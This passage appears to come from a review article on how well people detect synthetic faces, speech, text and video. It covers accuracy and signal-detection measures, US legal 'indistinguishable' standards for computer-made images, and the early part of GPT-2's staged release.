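# Human ability to detect synthetic media, and the policies built on it

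## How human detection is tested, and the average results across media

Synthetic media are text, images, audio or video that a computer model has produced or substantially altered. The model that produced or altered an item is called its generator. Studies often use two families of image generator: generative adversarial networks (GANs), which led the field until about 2021, and diffusion models, which have led it since 2022. A deepfake is a synthetic image, recording or video that misrepresents a person or event and could pass as authentic, though some researchers use the word for any convincing synthetic item, including text.

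For about twenty years, psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether people can tell synthetic items from authentic ones. Over the same period, companies, courts, schools and legislatures have made rules that depend on the answer. Some of these rules rely on viewers to spot fakes, and others apply only to fakes that a viewer could mistake for the real thing. Judging either kind of rule requires knowing how researchers run the tests, because a result of 55% can mean quite different things in two experiments.

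### Two kinds of test

In the usual test, a participant sees or hears one item at a time and judges whether it is authentic or synthetic. Some researchers offer only those two answers, while others use a scale. In *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023) had people rate each item from −3 (definitely not human) to +3 (definitely human), then scored the ratings as right or wrong.

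Other tests show participants an authentic and a synthetic item side by side and ask which is which, a format psychologists call two-alternative forced choice. This is easier than judging items one at a time because participants can compare the two. It also keeps any tendency a participant has to call everything real from affecting the result, because participants know that exactly one item in each pair is synthetic.

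Nobody scrolling through a news feed knows that, of course. Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, list forced choice among several laboratory conditions that do not occur in ordinary life, along with unlimited time, instant feedback and advance notice of what percentage of the items will be fake. Feedback probably does change scores. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online listening game that revealed the right answer after every clip. Participants got 67.0% right in their first five rounds, while those who had played more than 15 rounds got 71.0%. (Better players may also have stayed longer, so practice need not explain the whole gap.)

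### Accuracy, sensitivity and response bias

Detection accuracy is the share of all items, authentic and synthetic together, that a person classifies correctly. The chance level is the score a person would get by guessing, which is 50% when there are two equally common answers. Accuracy is easy to understand, but it depends on the mix of items as well as on the person. Someone who calls everything real, without detecting any difference between items, scores 50% if half the items are synthetic and 95% if one in twenty is.

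Signal detection theory separates what a person can perceive from how that person tends to answer. It needs two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of synthetic items that the person calls synthetic. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of authentic items that the person calls synthetic. The theory supposes that each item leaves the viewer with a weaker or stronger impression of fakeness, that these impressions follow one bell curve for authentic items and another, equally wide, for synthetic items, and that the viewer answers "synthetic" whenever the impression passes some cut-off. Then:

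d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion to a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell the two kinds of item apart. The criterion, c, measures response bias, a tendency to give one answer whatever the item. A c of 0 means no bias, a positive c means a bias towards "real", and a negative c means a bias towards "synthetic".

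For a person with no leaning toward either answer, accuracy on single items is the proportion of a standard bell curve below d′/2, and accuracy on pairs is the proportion below d′/√2. A d′ of 1 therefore gives about 69% on single items and 76% on pairs, which is one reason to be careful when comparing results from the two formats. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), each participant classified 18 videos. The average d′ was 0.66 and the average criterion was 0.02, which is almost neutral. The formula predicts 63% accuracy, and participants averaged 62%. Individuals ranged from 22% to 100%, so the average describes few of them well, but because each person saw only 18 videos, much of that spread must be luck.

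The criterion and d′ can change independently. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), a course raised analysts' d′ by 0.36 without detectably shifting their criterion, so they became better at telling real images from fake ones. If the course had only made them more willing to call any image fake, they would also have mislabeled more real images, but a score counting only the fakes they caught would still have risen.

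Response bias also changes the chance score for fakes taken alone. In *DF26* (2026), a test of deepfake video, participants correctly identified only 25.2% of the clips from one generator, but they also called 24.0% of the authentic clips fake. If a fake has no visible sign of its origin, participants should call it fake at that same rate, so the chance score is 24.0% rather than 50%. The corresponding d′ is about 0.04, which means participants could barely distinguish that generator's clips from real footage. They also had a strong tendency to answer "real".

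Müller and Choong's listening game, run in 2021 and again in 2026, shows a bias moving the other way, toward calling clips fake. Accuracy on fake speech hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have not become worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech but have grown distrustful of real speech. The criterion supports the claim about distrust, since it went from almost exactly 0 to about −0.10. The claim that people hear the flaws as well as before seems doubtful. The same percentages give a d′ of about 1.21 in 2021 and 0.92 in 2026, so listeners also became worse at telling the two kinds of clip apart. Their accuracy on fakes held up because they called clips fake more often.

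### A worked example

Cooke and colleagues tested 1,276 people, who correctly classified 64.6% of authentic items and 38.8% of items with synthetic content. The hit rate is 0.388 and the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.646 = 0.354. Their z-values are −0.285 and −0.375, so d′ is 0.09 and c is 0.33. Participants could barely tell synthetic items from authentic ones and had a marked bias towards answering "real". This calculation treats the whole sample as a single viewer, which tends to shrink d′ slightly.

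In that test about half the items were synthetic. If the same people browsed a feed in which 1 item in 20 was synthetic, and answered at the same rates, then out of 1,000 items they would flag about 19 of the 50 synthetic ones and about 336 of the 950 authentic ones. About 5.5% of the flagged items would be synthetic, compared with 5% of all items in the feed.

People who expect few fakes would probably flag fewer items, but with a d′ of 0.09 their choice of cut-off hardly matters. Viewers who flagged only 5% of authentic items would catch about 6% of the synthetic ones, and about 6% of their flags would be correct.

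Even accurate viewers make many false accusations when synthetic items are rare. At the 2021 rates from the listening game, among the best that ordinary people have achieved in a large test, about 12% of the flags in such a feed would be correct. If a viewer judged both real and synthetic items correctly 95% of the time, half of their accusations would still be wrong. The same problem affects any search for rare things, including searches by automated detectors (software that estimates whether an item is synthetic).

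### Results across media

The largest synthesis of this research, *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), is a meta-analysis, meaning it statistically combines the results of earlier studies. It pooled 137 results from 56 papers on high-quality fakes, with 86,155 participants in total.

Two experiments each used a single procedure to test several media. Frank and colleagues surveyed 3,002 people in the USA, Germany and China between June and September 2022, and analysed 2,609 after excluding those who took unusually little or much time or gave every item the same rating. Each person judged either 30 speech clips, 30 news articles or 32 photographs of faces, half of them authentic and half synthetic. Tacotron 2, a text-to-speech model, generated the synthetic speech, and StyleGAN2, a GAN, generated the synthetic faces. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model,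 wrote each synthetic article from the headline and summary of a real story. Participants knew that both kinds of item were present but not in what proportions.

Cooke and colleagues built their survey to resemble a social media feed. Participants scrolled through the items, were reminded to browse at their normal pace, and got no feedback. The 194 items included faces, animals, food, landscapes and clips of people talking in 13 languages. All the synthetic items came from tools that were publicly available before 2024.

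*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and the first months of 2026. Ramos judged the studies too different to pool and instead counted how many of their 34 estimates were above 50% by more than sampling error could explain.

| Medium | Diel and colleagues: pooled accuracy (95% confidence interval) | Frank and colleagues: accuracy in USA / Germany / China | Cooke and colleagues: accuracy | Ramos: estimates reliably above 50% |
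|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% (38.2–83.2) | 50.6% / 59.2% / 51.7% | 53.7% | 3 of 3 |
| Images | 53.2% (42.1–64.6) | 48.6% / 45.9% / 49.9% | 49.4% | 3 of 7 |
| Text | 52.0% (37.4–65.9) | 51.5% / 54.5% / 52.5% | not tested | 2 of 24 |
| Video | 57.3% (47.8–66.6) | not tested | 50.7% without sound, 54.5% with sound | none reviewed |
| All | 55.5% (48.9–62.1) | not pooled | 51.2% | 8 of 34 |

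Most of these numbers are close to 50%, but the usual summary that people do no better than chance slightly overstates the evidence. The confidence interval around Diel and colleagues' overall figure includes both 50% and 60%, so the data do not settle whether people beat chance. For audio, the interval is based on eight results and runs from 38% to 83%, which rules out very little. *As good as chance*, the preprint of the same paper, describes performance as "consistently at chance level" for all four media, a stronger claim than such wide intervals can support. A safer summary is that average performance is poor and that results differ widely between studies.

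Diel and colleagues also pooled odds ratios and got a detection rate of 39%, which they describe as below chance, but their pooled d′ did not differ significantly from chance. The two results are consistent if the 39% mostly reflects accuracy on fakes and people tend to answer "real", as they did in Cooke and colleagues' test, where accuracy on synthetic items was 38.8%.

Frank and colleagues found this tendency to answer "human" in every country and medium. American participants rated 72.2% of the synthetic speech clips and 73.7% of the real ones as human. They rated synthetic faces as human more often than photographs, 77.7% against 74.2%, and the gap was wider among Germans, 78.6% against 70.9%. Psychologists call it hyperrealism when people judge some synthetic items real more often than real ones. Chinese participants rated both synthetic and real items as human less often, and were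 about as accurate as the Americans.

Frank and colleagues asked participants how far they trust other people in general and gave them a short reasoning test that rewards reconsidering one's first answer. More trusting participants did better on authentic items and worse on synthetic ones in all three media. Participants who scored higher on the reasoning test did worse on authentic items and better on synthetic ones, with little overall gain. In signal detection terms, this looks much more like a difference in criterion (how readily people call an item synthetic) than in sensitivity (how well they tell synthetic items from authentic ones).

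People seem to do somewhat better with voices than with pictures or text, though the evidence is uneven. Frank and colleagues' participants did clearly better than guessing only on German speech, and Frank and colleagues suspect this was because the German clips were worse, more "robotic" and noisier than the others. In Cooke and colleagues' test, participants were less accurate on images of human faces (46.6%) than on animals (51.7%) or landscapes (54.7%). Adding the soundtrack to the same 30 video clips raised accuracy from 50.7% to 55.9%, but that comparison is flawed because participants had four answers to choose from for clips with sound, depending on whether the picture, the voice, both or neither was synthetic. Someone choosing evenly among the four would pick the exact answer 25% of the time and mark a clip as at least partly synthetic 75% of the time, yet Cooke and colleagues compare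 all their scores against 50%.

Ramos's count of eight estimates above chance also needs some care, because Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of raters and ignored how many items each rater judged. Many of the studies had very few raters. In one, two people who assess applications to a physical therapy programme picked out AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. In another, two expert poets both identified the AI-written poem. Neither study is among the eight, because two raters are too few. For the poets that is surely right, since two people guessing would both succeed a quarter of the time. The assessors' scores are unlikely to be luck if they rest on more than a handful of statements. The studies' own conclusions are no more reliable. Of the 30 studies, 17 state that people could not reliably beat chance and six state that they could, but Ramos lists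 one study of voice clones both among the 17 and among the eight estimates above 50%.

The review also contains a small experiment in which female participants held typed or spoken exchanges with a partner who might be a person or an AI chatbot. Those who knew beforehand that the partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. Only 21 people took part, so the exact figures mean little, but the experiment bears on the other results here because nearly every participant in this literature has had such a warning. Frank and colleagues think people would probably do worse outside the laboratory for this reason, though they say they can only speculate.

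### Why the averages do not make a trend

Comparing these studies by date does not show how quickly people are losing the ability to spot fakes. In speech, for example, Frank and colleagues' American participants recognised at most 28% of synthetic clips from Tacotron 2 in 2022, while Müller and Choong's players recognised 75.4% of clips from the family of older systems that includes Tacotron 2 in 2026. The gap probably reflects differences in who was tested and how, rather than a large improvement in people's ability to detect fakes. Frank and colleagues recruited a survey panel with national quotas and gave no feedback. Müller and Choong's participants were mostly young volunteers who chose to play a detection game, could replay every clip, and learned the answer each time.

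The choice of items matters at least as much. Researchers rarely test people on a random sample of a generator's output. Frank and colleagues took their synthetic faces from an earlier study, where researchers had checked them by hand for plain backgrounds and no obvious flaws. Diel and colleagues included only studies of high-quality fakes. Müller and Choong's game adapted as people played, showing more fakes from the systems that fooled them. These choices are reasonable, but each lowers accuracy below what people would achieve on a random sample of synthetic media. Two studies that select items differently will therefore differ in accuracy even if they are otherwise identical.

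The systematic review *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) found that performance varies with the viewer's cognitive ability, analytical thinking and familiarity with the subject, and with the quality of the fake. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) treats detection as something that changes as generators improve and people get used to their output, so it dates both its images (July 2025) and the judgements (late 2025 to early 2026). Few earlier studies are this careful about dates, though Frank and colleagues did write that their conclusions have "an expiration date", and noted that diffusion models had almost completely replaced GANs while their survey was running.

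A single test that includes several generators avoids most of these problems. The same people judge everything under the same instructions and, if the researchers mix the items, against the same authentic ones. The false-alarm rate is then the same for every generator, so a difference in hit rate between two generators reflects a difference in how detectable they are. Such tests find large differences. *What you see is not what you get anymore* (Högemann, Betke and Thomas, 2025) tested 104 people on 25 real images and 25 from five generators. According to Ramos's summary, participants recognised 63.7% of the AI images overall but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev. In the 2026 listening game, players recognised 61.3% of clips from commercial services and 76.8% of clips from one family of non-commercial models. The score on fakes was nearly the same in 2021 and 2026, but it does not show these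 differences because the later game mixed older systems with newer ones.

Images from newer generators are not always harder to detect. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that detection of photographs in general fell from about 71% for early versions of the image generator Midjourney to 54% for models released since 2025. But *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested faces from five generators and found that those from the most recent were not necessarily the hardest to detect. Such tests are limited because they show old and new images to today's viewers, and a viewer in 2026 may have learned to recognise a style that fooled almost everyone in 2020.

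### Two ways a rule can depend on perception

Some policies work only if people can spot synthetic items. Examples are public advice to look closely at the hands in a photograph and a school's expectation that teachers will notice machine-written essays. Often nobody chose this reliance; there is just no other safeguard. Cooke and colleagues call the targeted person's own eyes and ears one of today's "principal defenses" against deceptive synthetic media, and conclude from their results that depending on them is no longer feasible.

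Other policies set a realism threshold, meaning they apply only to items realistic enough for someone to mistake for real. For example, a law may ban images that viewers would take for photographs, or require labels on them, but not cover cartoons. The threshold is usually meant to exempt satire, animation and crude edits.

Poor human detection undermines policies that rely on viewers to spot synthetic media. Policies with a realism threshold still work when people are easily fooled, and they cover more items because more pass for real. They are harder to apply to borderline items, because the person deciding whether an item qualifies usually knows it is synthetic.

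Policies that rely on viewers to spot fakes need different measurements from policies that set a realism threshold. Relying on viewers depends on the hit rate among people who have had no warning, and on the share of their suspicions that would be correct when fakes are rare. The 51.2% average in Cooke and colleagues' test measures neither. A realism threshold depends on how viewers respond to the particular item, and on how the rule is worded. If a rule covers whatever most people would believe to be real, the average synthetic item would fall under it, since participants in that test took 61.2% of synthetic items for authentic. But they accepted only 64.6% of the authentic items, so a fair number of genuine photographs and recordings would probably fail if each were judged by majority vote. If a rule instead covers items that people cannot distinguish from real ones, the relevant measure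 is d′, and a side-by-side comparison would be a stricter test than judgements of single items. An image can satisfy the first rule and not the second, because most people scrolling past would believe it but most people comparing it with a photograph would pick it out.

Any decision of either type rests on an assumption, stated or not, about what people can perceive. That assumption can be identified and compared with what tests of the medium had shown when the decision was made and what they have shown since. Whether the policy worked is a separate question, because a policy based on a wrong assumption can still succeed, for instance if few people try to deceive anyone, and one based on a correct assumption can fail if nobody enforces it.

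## Computer-made faces and the US legal standard of “indistinguishable”

US federal law has applied a realism threshold to some computer-made images since 2003, before most rules about synthetic media existed. The threshold comes from the law on child sexual abuse material, which federal statutes call child pornography. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed states to ban such material even when it is not legally obscene, because producing it involves the abuse of real children. Computer graphics then raised the question of whether a ban could also cover images made without using a child.

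In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban on child pornography to any sexually explicit image that “is, or appears to be,” of a minor. The Supreme Court struck that wording down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, objected that the words could cover films with adult actors, and that an image made without a real child lacks the link to abuse on which the Court's earlier ruling in *Ferber* rested.

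Two of the government's arguments depended on what viewers can perceive. The first was that computer-made images are indistinguishable from real ones, circulate in the same market and so help to sustain it. Kennedy found this “somewhat implausible”. If the two were interchangeable, he reasoned, the lawful images would drive out the illegal ones, since few people would risk prosecution for something a computer could supply. The second argument was that experts may be unable to tell real images from computer-made ones, so a guilty defendant could escape by claiming that a computer had made the pictures. The majority answered that the government may not suppress lawful speech to make unlawful speech easier to prosecute, and that protected speech “does not become unprotected merely because it resembles the latter.”

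Other justices were more worried about future technology. Clarence Thomas noted that the government could not name a defendant acquitted on the claim that the images were computer-made, but he wanted to leave room for a narrower law if prosecution ever became impossible. Sandra Day O'Connor would have upheld the ban for images “virtually indistinguishable” from real children, and cited the animated film *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within* (2001) as an example of what computers could already do. Chief Justice William Rehnquist traced the phrase to a 1996 Senate report about images that would deceive “unsuspecting viewers”.

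### The 2003 and 2025 definitions

Congress used O'Connor's phrase the following year in the PROTECT Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2003) said the bill was meant to restore the government's ability to prosecute these offences. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, the ban now covers sexually explicit computer images of minors and any computer image “indistinguishable from” one. An image is “indistinguishable” if an ordinary person viewing it “would conclude that the depiction is of an actual minor”. Drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings are exempt.

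The US legal standard of "indistinguishable" tests whether a viewer believes an image shows a real person. The viewer makes one judgement about one image and doesn't have to compare it with a photograph, although the word suggests a comparison.

A separate clause, which has no realism test, covers images created or altered to show an identifiable minor. The Court in *Ashcroft* did not consider the 1996 version of this clause because nobody had challenged it, though Kennedy remarked that such images “implicate the interests of real children”. Federal law has therefore required realism when the child is invented, but not when the child is real and recognisable.

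Congress did not follow that pattern when it turned to intimate images of adults. In the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the U.S. Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, with separate offences for authentic images and for “digital forgeries”. A digital forgery shows a real person, and someone must have created or altered it by technological means. It must also be such that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find it “indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual”. Where the victim is an adult, prosecutors must further prove that:

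- the victim did not consent to publication;
- the image shows nothing the victim had voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting;
- the image is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher intended harm or caused it.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor.

Congress did not define “indistinguishable” in the 2025 Act. A court could borrow the 2003 definition and ask whether a reasonable person would think the image was real. It could also read the word literally and ask whether that person could tell the image from an authentic one, which is a harder standard for a fake to meet.

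### Jurors and computer graphics

The law after *Ashcroft* also relied on viewers, in this case jurors, to judge whether images were computer-generated. Holmes, Banks and Farid (2016) give this as the reason for their experiments in *Assessing and Improving the Identification of Computer-Generated Portraits*. A defence lawyer needed only to claim that the images were computer-generated, and the prosecutor then had to prove otherwise. Holmes and colleagues argue that the PROTECT Act did not solve this problem, because juries hesitate to imprison someone over images that harmed no child. Courts had not yet widely adopted software to identify computer-generated images, so jurors usually judged for themselves.

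In 2012, Farid and Bravo tested how well people could tell computer-generated faces from photographs, using faces that artists had rendered before 2010. For their 2016 study, Holmes and colleagues collected 30 computer-generated faces rendered between 2013 and 2015 and matched each with a photograph of a person of similar age, sex, race and pose. They equalised brightness and contrast across the set, then asked 250 online workers to classify all 60 pictures without feedback. Another 250 did the same task after viewing 20 labelled examples, ten of each kind, for at least three seconds each.

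Holmes and colleagues measured bias with β, which is related to the criterion c by ln β = d′ × c. A β of 1 means no bias, and a higher β means a bias towards answering “photograph”. The last two columns below are calculated from d′ and β.

| Test | d′ | β | Computer-made faces identified | Photographs identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farid and Bravo, faces from before 2010 | 2.46 | 2.37 | about 81% | about 94% |
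| Holmes and colleagues, no training | 1.64 | 2.46 | about 61% | about 91% |
| Holmes and colleagues, after 20 examples | 1.73 | 1.51 | about 73% | about 87% |

When Congress wrote “indistinguishable” into law in 2003, ordinary viewers could probably still recognise most computer-made faces. Rehnquist had wanted to defer to Congress's finding that technology would “soon” make prosecution all but impossible, but as a forecast about human eyesight, that finding was many years premature.

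In the table, a little training raised participants' overall accuracy from about 76% to 80%, which seems more modest than Holmes and colleagues' claim that it “greatly improves accuracy”. Sensitivity barely changed, and accuracy rose because participants became more willing to answer “computer-generated”. That also raised the share of real photographs they mistook for computer graphics from about 9% to 13%, an error that can let a guilty defendant go free.

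The experiment used only heads and shoulders. Holmes and colleagues thought that whole bodies interacting with their surroundings would be harder to render and easier to recognise as computer-made. They expected people to be able to tell computer-made portraits from photographs for a few more years.

### GAN faces and hyperrealism

Two decades after *Ashcroft*, the images that O'Connor and Rehnquist had worried about existed, at least for faces. StyleGAN2 appeared in 2020, and Nightingale and Farid tested its faces in a 2022 study. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* describes how people often failed to tell GAN faces of that period from real ones, and even judged them more trustworthy.

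Further research found that hyperrealism was strongest for White synthetic faces. The usual explanation is that a generator trained mostly on photographs of White people produces White faces close to the average of its training set, and viewers mistake typical faces for real ones. If that were the full explanation, hyperrealism would largely be a result of one generator's training data.

*Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent* challenges that explanation. Its two small studies, of 68 and 101 people, compared poor-quality webcam photographs of real faces with synthetic faces that ChatGPT-4o was instructed to make similar. Most participants judged the synthetic faces to be real more often than the real ones, and the effect was not limited to White faces. A polished face may look more like what people expect of a photograph than a bad webcam picture does.

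The University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026) describes an experiment in which 126 people aged 18 to 89 had their brains scanned while they rated how real 80 faces looked. Half of the faces were synthetic. Both younger and older adults rated the synthetic faces as more real than the real ones, older adults by a wider margin. The anterior insula, a region that helps people notice information calling for caution, was less active when participants looked at synthetic faces. But its activity did not differ significantly between the age groups, so it cannot explain why older adults were more deceived. The university did not name the generator in its announcement, so the result is hard to compare with those of other studies.

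The portrait study suggests the opposite. Its 1,664 participants each judged 20 portraits, drawn from 70 real photographs, 70 images from ChatGPT-4o and 70 from Google's Imagen 3. They averaged 85.2% correct, with a median of 90%. Two-thirds of the pool was synthetic, so if each set of 20 had the same proportion, someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored 67%. Even so, participants did far better than people did with StyleGAN2 faces. Portraits from ChatGPT-4o were harder to identify than those from Imagen 3.

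Accuracy varied widely between viewers. Among people using phones, it fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age, or 18 points over 30 years. Among people using computers, it fell by 0.23 points per year. Women in their sixties who used phones scored 16 points below men of the same age. No such gap appeared among computer users, but few of them were older. It is not obvious whether a legal test based on an “ordinary” or “reasonable” person should assume the accuracy of a 25-year-old using a computer or a 65-year-old using a phone.

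### Five generators in one experiment

Guo and colleagues tested five generators with the same procedure, which makes the results easier to compare than those of separate studies. They recruited 608 English-speaking adults online and analysed 524 after excluding people who failed attention checks, skipped questions or finished in under six minutes. Each person saw fakes from only one generator. The generators were three GANs (StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3 and GRAM-HD), the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 3.5 (SD3.5), and the image generator inside OpenAI's GPT-5. The real faces came from Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a public set of photographs.

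Before training, participants judged ten single images and ten pairs. They then took one of two courses, followed by an equivalent test with new images. To write the courses, Guo and colleagues had examined 500 synthetic faces and 500 photographs and sorted the visible flaws into four groups: the face itself, the overall style, the background, and accessories such as earrings. The general course, a five-minute video with ten practice questions, covered flaws across all five generators. The specific course, a video of one to three minutes with five questions, covered only the generator that the person would be tested on. Both courses explained the answer to every practice question.

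| Generator (year) | Single-image accuracy, general course: before → after | Single-image accuracy, specific course: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| SD3.5 (2024) | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

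The oldest generator, StyleGAN2, was the hardest to detect. The order was much the same for pairs, where baseline accuracy ranged from 62% for StyleGAN2 to between 93% and 97% for SD3.5. Each figure comes from only 46 to 60 people. The two GPT-5 groups differed by seven points before any training, so small differences in the table mean little.

Guo and colleagues attribute the order to the kind of flaw each generator leaves. StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 make local mistakes, such as hair that merges into skin or mismatched earrings. StyleGAN3 also leaves a pattern of tiny ovals and diamonds in the skin that people can see clearly only under magnification. SD3.5 and GPT-5 faces mostly share an idealised, over-finished look that a viewer can notice without searching. The researchers found no malformed teeth, pupils or ears in their GPT-5 sample, yet untrained people still recognised at least three-quarters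 of the images correctly, probably because of that look.

The choice of real photographs probably matters too. They came from FFHQ, the dataset used to train the standard StyleGAN face models, so those models produce faces in the same style. GPT-5 and SD3.5 generated images from written prompts, so their output was not especially likely to match that style.

Neither explanation suggests that newer generators are less capable of deceiving people. The idealised look is partly a default, and someone who wants to deceive can ask for a different one. The webcam study did roughly this with ChatGPT-4o, whose portraits participants in the portrait study usually recognised as synthetic. Unlike the portrait study, Epoch AI's comparison of general photographs found newer images harder to detect. Guo and colleagues' result is best read as a measurement of what five generators produce when asked for a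 good portrait.

On single images, the specific course had its clearest advantage over the general course for the two newest generators, at 14.8 points for SD3.5 and 11.3 for GPT-5. Its advantages for the GANs were not statistically reliable. The general course, which taught a long list of possible flaws, made people worse at SD3.5 because they began to see those flaws in real photographs and call the photographs fake. It also made them less accurate on real photographs in the StyleGAN3 and GPT-5 tests.

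The specific course requires knowing which generator made the image. Participants in the experiment always received the lesson for the right generator, but a juror or a person looking at a stranger's profile picture would not know which lesson to apply. Their position would be closer to that of participants who took the general course.

Five months later, 342 of the participants returned and repeated the final test without seeing the lessons again. None of the 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant fall, and the average changes ranged from −7.3 to +6.4 points. This is encouraging, since most training studies test people only on the day of training. The returners saw the same images, but results were similar on 20 new ones, which makes it less likely that people had remembered the answers. However, a third of the sample had dropped out, and the groups were too small to rule out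 a moderate decline. The study had no untrained group, so some of the original gain may have come from practice.

### How the standard has fared

A realism threshold should cover more images as generators improve, and since 2003 it broadly has. When Congress passed the PROTECT Act that year, an ordinary person would have recognized most computer-made faces as fake, whereas now they would take many of them for real. But the growth has been uneven. In a study by Guo and colleagues, participants knew that fakes were present and spotted more than 90% of the SD3.5 portraits before training. On that evidence, a typical 2024 portrait would fall outside the threshold, while one from 2020 might fall within it. Viewers who were not warned would presumably take more of both for real.

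Jurors also have a different task from the participants in these experiments, who decide whether an image is real or computer-made. A juror in a forgery case has already heard evidence that the image is fake and must imagine how it would look to someone who has not. People who know the answer tend to find it obvious, so jurors may apply a stricter standard for "indistinguishable" than unwarned viewers would.

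Courts have given realism less weight than Congress has. In *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), published by Law.co, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit considered AI-generated images that the government conceded depicted no actual child. Prosecutors had relied on a different part of the PROTECT Act, which bans obscene depictions of minors even if the child is not real and the picture is not realistic. The court held on 25 August 2026 that this provision was unconstitutional as applied to possession at home, because *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the private possession of obscene material. The appeal did not cover the charges of producing and distributing the images, or of sending them to a minor.

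The government had argued that AI images are becoming so hard to tell from real ones that prosecutors will struggle to prove that any given image shows a real child. The judges called this “still identical” to the argument that the Supreme Court rejected in 2002. They expressed misgivings about applying such an old precedent, but held that only the Supreme Court could change it. Two of the three added that the Court's guidance would help, and noted that Justices Thomas and O'Connor had foreseen the problem.

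*Anderegg* did not decide whether the “indistinguishable” definition is constitutional. That definition makes resemblance the test, which is in tension with Kennedy's sentence about resemblance. In its favour, it is much narrower than the 1996 wording, and three justices were ready to uphold something like it in 2002. Prosecutors can avoid the issue by proving obscenity instead, and obscenity law also covers images that nobody would mistake for photographs. Hall and Carpenter (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asked the Supreme Court to review a client's conviction over what they describe as a hand-drawn cartoon of no real or real-looking person.

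For forgeries of real people, the main objection to the threshold is that the harm does not depend on realism. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act itself, psychological harm is sufficient. Someone whose classmates pass round a clumsy fake can be humiliated even if they all know it is fake. Realism matters more for reputation, because a viewer who does not believe the picture is not misled about the person. The threshold therefore protects victims when viewers might believe they posed for an image, but not when the fake was never meant to convince anyone.

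The threshold can be defended as a way to keep a criminal law away from caricature and crude jokes, which US courts are reluctant to let the government punish. But the Act already excludes matters of public concern and requires harm or the intent to cause it, so much political satire would be safe without a realism test. *Ashcroft* also supports the threshold less than it appears to, because Kennedy's reasoning depended on the absence of a real victim. The case for punishing crude forgeries of identifiable people seems fairly strong, although neither *Ashcroft* nor *Anderegg* settles whether the First Amendment would allow it.

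A victim of a crude fake may still be able to have it taken down. The Act gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removal requests. They must remove a reported image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, a duty the Federal Trade Commission enforces. The duty covers any “intimate visual depiction” published without consent, and its wording does not mention whether viewers could tell the image from a real one. A moderator who receives a valid request therefore does not need to judge realism, and the Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith.

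It is uncertain whether the phrase "intimate visual depiction" covers synthetic images. Congress took its meaning from a 2022 law that lets victims sue over authentic images. According to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from NAAG, the association of US attorneys general, it is unsettled whether that law also applies to forgeries, and the 2025 Act supports arguments on both sides. The Act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction, which suggests that the phrase includes fakes. But it also creates separate offences for authentic images and forgeries and leaves the 2022 law unamended, which suggests that victims can sue only over authentic images. The 2025 Act contains no express right to sue of its own.

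## Machine-written text and the staged release of GPT-2

Congress wrote its threshold for computer-made images years before most such images could meet it, but with text the technology came first. In February 2019 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, had a model that could write a passable news story and had to decide whether to publish it. No survey had yet measured how many readers would believe the output.

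GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, and when a user supplies an opening line, it writes a continuation in roughly the same style. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the full version and release a much smaller one, because it feared people would use large language models “to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale”. The misuses it had in mind were misleading news, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing.

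GPT-2's writing was uneven. A user needed a few tries to get a good sample, and even on familiar topics such as Brexit only about half of the samples were reasonable. Some samples described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

OpenAI held the model back because it doubted that readers could recognise machine-written text unaided. It wrote that the public would have to become more sceptical of text online, as deepfakes had already made necessary for images. Its decision depended on what people could perceive, as do policies that rely on viewers to detect synthetic media, although OpenAI had less confidence in that ability.

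### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models generally write more coherent text. The scores come from a survey by OpenAI's research partners at Cornell University.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | none published |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
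| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

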